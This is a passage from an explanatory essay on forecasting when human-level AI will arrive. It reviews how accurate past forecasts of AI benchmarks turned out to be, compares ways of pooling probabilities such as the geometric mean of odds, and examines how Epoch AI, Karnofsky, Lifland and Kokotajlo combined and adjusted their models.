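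Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the present trend. The comparison slightly favors the rules, because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

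In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, AI policy researcher Brundage (2018) gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He too did best where he could extend a measured trend, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was fashionable.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel has also been too cautious about AI. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

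However, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% is about three problems. When the Institute asked the question, the four best models had each solved one problem, making three different problems in total, and GPT-5.2 later solved five.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of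 the pace. Doubling every four months would have given more than six hours by the end of the year.

People who follow AI closely have made more accurate forecasts, at least when predicting one year ahead. Epoch AI reports how accurately 421 of them answered questions about 2025. Half of this group expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
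| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

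Some of these forecasts were easier than they look. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% around the time people were making their forecasts, so those who knew this started much closer to 40%. The revenue error is harder to excuse. The starting figure was a few months old, but tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19 billion.

### When forecasts were too early

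The errors have gone in both directions. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey, and 49 gave usable answers to both. The group's forecast for when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing had moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but if the earlier dates in the newest surveys are closer to the truth, these researchers revised their forecast in the wrong direction.

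Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved a lot, mostly towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait fell from about fifty years to about five as of 2025, even for questions that require robotic skills. The older forecasts were wrong by decades if AGI does arrive around 2030. If it doesn't, forecasters will have overreacted to a few years of good progress, and the older forecasts will look more accurate than they do now.

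Lifland and his colleagues have judged their forecast in *AI 2027* too fast and, more recently, too slow. When they pushed back their dates for full automation of coding by three to five years, Lifland thought that his own, more cautious median had held up better than the old model's. In a later update, they calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both judgements concern the pace of progress so far. The scenario's main prediction, superintelligence within a few years, has yet to be resolved.

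Kokotajlo says that *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario he based almost entirely on intuition, worked well enough for him to keep giving his intuition some weight when a model disagrees with it. One successful scenario is weak evidence for this approach, and the AI Futures Project itself guesses that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone.

### Do good benchmark forecasts mean good AGI forecasts?

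There are reasons to expect accuracy on past questions to carry over to forecasts of AGI. Levermore cites some evidence that people who forecast well on one topic tend to forecast well on others, though he found none on whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Some forecasters may also expect AGI late because they believe AI will improve slowly. Someone who believed this in 2022, and gave a gold medal by 2025 a 2% chance, now has a good reason to move their date earlier.

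But many people who give late dates expect scores to rise quickly and doubt that high scores will turn into useful work. This may be why people with late dates did about as well as the others in the 2025 exercise. The two kinds of forecast are also only loosely connected in the researchers' own answers. Between 2016 and 2019, their date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, while their date for human-level or high-level machine intelligence in the same surveys moved from 2058 to 2060.

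Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about risks over the rest of the century. This is indirect evidence about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because those beliefs were about catastrophes and few of the 38 resolved questions were about AI.

Much therefore depends on whether AI's usefulness rises with its test scores. Epoch AI notes that the research problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves several jobs at once and millions of lines of code. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster revisited a list of things AI agents were not expected to be able to do. One of these, organising an ordinary wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, still seemed well beyond the agents. Revenue, however, suggests that AI is already useful in practice. Customers spent almost twice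 as much as even a group expecting rapid progress had predicted, and people rarely pay that much for systems that only do well on tests.

Benchmark results can thus be evidence against a forecaster who expected slow technical progress, but they can't settle a dispute between two people who expected the same scores. Questions about the economy would test their competing views more directly. The tournament includes some that resolve in 2030, such as what share of people in rich countries will be in the labour force and what share of American output will come from software and information services.

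## How are the methods combined into one forecast?

A forecaster who uses surveys, a historical comparison and a model will have several probabilities for the same date. Suppose three methods give a 5%, 30% and 70% chance that human-level AI arrives by a certain year. The forecaster first has to check that all three use the same definition of "human-level AI", and can then combine the probabilities into one in two standard ways.

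### Two ways to average

The plain average is (5% + 30% + 70%) ÷ 3 = 35%.

The *geometric mean of odds* works with the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 30% is odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or 0.4286. The forecaster multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root:

(0.0526 × 0.4286 × 2.3333)^(1/3) = 0.375.

Odds of 0.375 are a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or 27%.

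The plain average is exactly right if one of the methods is correct and the forecaster has no idea which. If the forecaster trusts some methods more than others, each method is weighted by the probability that its assumptions are true. The geometric mean is suitable when several people have each considered everything they know and none of them knows the whole truth.

As with the survey answers, the choice of average matters most when one number is extreme. If the lowest method gives 0.5% instead of 5%, the plain average falls only from 35% to 33.5%, but the geometric mean falls from 27% to 15%. That larger drop is useful if the low figure comes from someone with inside knowledge, but dangerous if it comes from a faulty equation. When one model gives a 50% chance and another gives one in a billion, the geometric mean is about 0.003%, which makes sense only if you are almost certain that the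 second model is sound. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum essay that favours the plain average, describes a person who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust.

The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. If a new result triples the odds from each method, the three probabilities become 14%, 56% and 88%. The geometric mean gives 53% whether the forecaster pools the old figures and then triples the odds, or pools the new figures. The plain average gives 62% if the forecaster pools first and 52% if they update first. These last two figures would match only if the forecaster also gave more weight to the methods that made the result more likely, which people who average with fixed weights tend to forget.

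Research on pooling mildly favours the geometric mean of odds. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 people had answered, and the geometric mean beat the plain average and the median. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean had a Brier score of 0.130, against 0.138 for the plain average (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122 respectively, about twice the gain from switching from the plain average to the geometric mean.

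Satopää and colleagues got the best results by also *extremizing*, which means raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring the odds, for example, turns the 27% in the example above into 12%. The reasoning is that people who each hold a different clue will each be too cautious, so their average will be too cautious given what the group knows as a whole. On the Metaculus questions, extremizing gave no clear benefit.

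These tests all used questions that resolved fairly soon and had many forecasters. Nobody can run such a test on three methods and a single unprecedented event. Extremizing looks especially unwise for AI timelines, because it assumes the forecasts rest on largely separate evidence.

### When agreement is worth less than it seems

In their guide, Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and computing models as independent methods, and argue that this makes their common shift towards earlier dates a stronger signal. The claim of independence is less well supported than the guide's own warning that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

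Some forecasters use models to make their own forecasts. According to Epoch AI, a major reason the Samotsvety group moved its dates earlier was that its members had come to rely more on detailed models of AI and less on historical base rates. The commentator in Astral Codex Ten mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines, favoring Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Anyone who counts both that forecast and the project's own is counting much of the same work twice.

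Modellers take inputs from forecasters and from each other. Davidson's model and GATE both use Cotra's estimates of training requirements. One of Epoch AI's models gives a median of 2036 for transformative AI with its default inputs, 2052 with inputs from the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and 2065 with inputs from the superforecasters. When forecasters supply the inputs, the model's result partly reflects their opinions. Nearly everyone, including the AI Futures Project and the commentator, also follows METR's time horizon.

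A forecaster who treats related methods as independent will be too confident. Suppose they start with a 20% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2035, or odds of 0.25. Three methods then point to early arrival, and each result is three times as likely if AI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. If the results are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 27, to 6.75, and the probability becomes 87%. But if all three come from reading the same chart, they should count as one result, which raises the odds only threefold, to 0.75, and the probability to 43%.

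Most real cases lie between these two. If *n* methods have equally large errors and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent methods. With a correlation of 0.7, three methods are worth 1.25 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.4. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, so 0.7 is only an illustration, but it shows why adding another forecast from the same circle achieves so little.

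Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* found that most recent median forecasts put transformative AI 10 to 40 years away. It advises caution about this similarity, partly because of *information cascades*, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it. One precaution is to consider how much each forecast would change if a particular piece of evidence, such as METR's chart, turned out to be worthless. Forecasts that would all change together should share a single weight instead of each getting its own.

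### Karnofsky's and Epoch AI's combinations

In 2021 Karnofsky used expert surveys, Davidson's historical method and Cotra's biological anchors to forecast a 50% chance by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI classes this as a judgement because no formula produced it, but his weights can be roughly inferred. Cotra's model gave almost 80% by 2100 and Davidson's method gave 20%, so the plain average is about 50%. To get two-thirds from those two alone, he would have had to give Cotra's model about 80% of the weight. The surveys probably also moved him towards his forecast, since the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance by 2061, close to his own date. Cotra's and Davidson's reports both came from his own organisation, so even this careful combination drew on a fairly narrow range of thinking.

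In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) gave five models explicit weights. They asked eight Epoch AI staff members how likely each model was to be essentially accurate, and averaged the answers.

| Model | Average weight | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Davidson's historical method | 28% | 11% | 20% |
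| Shifts between growth modes, based on Hanson's work | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Counting the major insights AI still needs | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 3% | 25% | 88% |
| Weighted average, from fitted curves | | 27% | 54% |

The combined median of 2089 comes from averaging the staff's weights, which hides how much they disagreed. One person gave biological anchors 83% of the weight and another gave them 14%. The chance of arrival by 2050 is about 41% with the first person's weights and about 16% with the second's.

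The staff also weighted five judgement-based forecasts, including those from Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky, and gave Samotsvety's the most weight, at 40%. Wynroe and colleagues combined these forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, because each was meant to take everything into account, and got a median of 2045. They had used the plain average for the models because each model starts from different assumptions.

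The choice of rule explains little of the 44-year gap between the two medians, since a plain average of the judgement-based forecasts also gives about 57% by 2050. The gap exists mainly because the people expected AI much sooner than most of the models predicted, especially the historical models.

Averaging 2089 and 2045 as though they were separate findings would be a mistake, because Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky's drew on both hers and Davidson's. The reasoning behind the plain average is also weak here, because it requires exactly one of the five models to be right. Davidson deliberately left out most of the evidence that Cotra used, so their models could both be sound. If they are, it makes sense to start from his result and update it with her evidence.

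### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's adjustments

Because a model leaves things out, its makers often adjust its results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland published his model's results and his own forecast side by side. The first two rows cover the arrival of the automated coder, and the last two cover the time from then to superintelligence.

| | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
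| Median arrival | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile of arrival | 2062 | 2085 |
| Takeoff in under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Takeoff in under three years | 43% | 60% |

He forecast later dates mainly because the model probably contained mistakes he hadn't found. He allowed less for such mistakes than he had with the *AI 2027* model, because he and his colleagues had tested the new one more thoroughly.

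The other reason was that the model assumes the supply of training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a bit, at least if developers can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

For takeoff, he again thought that correcting undiscovered mistakes would slow the predicted progress, but that including known omissions would speed it up by more. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to speed up than software does, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. The model also leaves out the shift he expected towards research that needs less computing power.

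In 57% of the simulations, takeoff lasted three years or more. Raising the chance of a shorter takeoff from 43% to 60% implies that about three in ten of those slow cases would have finished within three years if the model had included the missing factors. Of the simulations in which takeoff lasted a year or more, only about one in twenty would have finished in less than a year. This smaller share fits his reasoning, since new factories can't do much in a few months.

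Kokotajlo kept his model's median and widened both ends of the distribution. He gave a 9% chance that the transformation would begin by the end of 2026, and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. After watching five years of rapid progress, he felt that the automated coder couldn't be more than five years away, and he had private information that also suggested an earlier date. But he wanted to err on the side of caution, and he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend. Like Lifland, he also moved some probability from slow takeoff to fast takeoff.

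His treatment of the private information is questionable. He planned to review his forecast within about three months and expected to move it earlier. But a forecaster who already expects to move in a particular direction should move now, by the average amount they expect. (His median did move earlier in the next update.)

### Does adjusting by hand help?

Critics can reasonably question the use of a model if its makers then change its answer. Lifland and Kokotajlo also chose many of the inputs by intuition, so their intuitions affect the forecast twice. Someone who feels that human-level AI will arrive soon can choose inputs that give an early date and then distrust a late result.

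However, leaving the model's result unadjusted means assuming that the model has no errors, which is worse than making almost any adjustment. Lifland also published the model's output, his own figures and a list of the adjustments he had considered, so readers can reject any of those adjustments.

His adjustments have a mixed record so far. By his own assessment, his adjustment to the *AI 2027* model's result improved the forecast. His next adjustment, from late 2030 to mid-2032, now looks like a step in the wrong direction, because his team's November 2026 forecast implies that the automated coder will probably arrive well before mid-2032. Neither case is settled, because the milestones haven't arrived, and two cases would be weak evidence even if they were.

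An adjustment is easiest to defend when it corrects for a specific omission, such as data or chip production, because other people can dispute its size and later models can include the missing factor. Undiscovered mistakes could make a forecast too early or too late, so they are a better reason to widen it than to shift it. Lifland mostly widened his, moving the 90th percentile by 23 years and the median by less than two. Forecasters can also check for bias by asking whether they would have made the same adjustment to a model that gave 2040.

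### Why forecast arrival and takeoff together?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives early and a 40% chance that takeoff is fast. These two figures don't determine the chance that both happen, the case that leaves the least time to prepare.

| Chance of fast takeoff after early arrival | After late arrival | Chance of early arrival and fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 30% |
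| 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% |

The overall chance of a fast takeoff is 40% in all three rows, but the most dangerous combination is three times as likely in the first row as in the last.

The link between when AGI arrives and how fast AI then improves also affects when far more capable AI would appear. The commentator in Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 75% by 2045. For AI surpassing the greatest human experts in 90% of fields, the commentator gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year after AGI and 75% that it takes less than ten. If early arrival goes with fast progress, AGI in 2027 might lead to this more capable AI in 2028, and AGI in 2045 might lead to it in 2055. If early arrival goes with slow progress, the dates would be 2037 and 2046. Both patterns fit the separate forecasts.

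In the AI Futures Project's model, early arrival and fast development are fairly strongly linked. Overall, 17% of simulations accelerate at least as fast as the *AI 2027* model, but 35% of those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 do. This is partly because some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. The modellers also assumed that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste probably will too.

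Kokotajlo doubts the link between arrival and takeoff because computing power would have accumulated by the time of a late arrival. He adds that the first methods to work would probably waste much of that power, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. Lifland adjusted arrival and takeoff separately and didn't say how strongly he thinks they are linked.

If human-level AI arrives late because each step needs enormous amounts of computing power and research, the steps after it will probably be slow too. But if it arrives late because researchers lack one crucial idea while chips keep accumulating, progress could be very fast once someone finds that idea. The model mainly represents the first kind of delay. A forecaster who takes the second seriously should weaken the link between late arrival and slow later progress, and might reverse it for the latest dates.

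### Using a wide forecast

Lifland's forecast runs from a 10% chance by mid-2027 to a 90% chance by 2085. Decisions rarely depend on the median of such a forecast.

If keeping an emergency team ready cost a government $10 million a year, and not having one when the automated coder arrived would cost it $200 million, the team would be worth keeping in any year when the chance of arrival was above 5%. Lifland's forecast implies that, if the automated coder hasn't yet arrived, its chance of arriving averages about 11% a year between mid-2027 and mid-2032, and about 3% a year from then until 2085. The government should therefore have the team in place well before the median date. If the automated coder still hasn't arrived some time after that date, the team may no longer be worth keeping.

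Decisions that are hard to reverse depend more on the late end of the forecast. A country that stopped training doctors because it expected machines to replace them in the 2030s would be short of doctors for many years if the forecast was wrong. Lifland thinks there is about a 50% chance that even the automated coder will arrive after mid-2032.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do. Planners look for scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans, without waiting for experts to agree on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues also argue that preparing for a difficult scenario often produces tools that help in easier ones. They would adjust safety and workforce policies in response to different kinds of evidence, and continue investing in innovation whatever the timeline.

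They advise choosing in advance which observations would trigger a review. One of their examples is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Keeping the separate forecasts as well as the combined one is useful for such a review. In the example with 5%, 30% and 70%, if the planner gives the three methods equal weight and the year passes without human-level AI, the weights should become 49%, 36% and 15%. A planner who had kept only the 35% average couldn't calculate these new weights, and wouldn't know which method's later predictions to take more seriously.

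Even a good forecast may not be enough for a decision-maker to know what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can know an event has a 20% chance and still know little about whether a particular action would change that chance. For example, the AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. A government considering a deliberate slowdown would also need a forecast that assumes one, and the difference between the two forecasts would matter more than either median.
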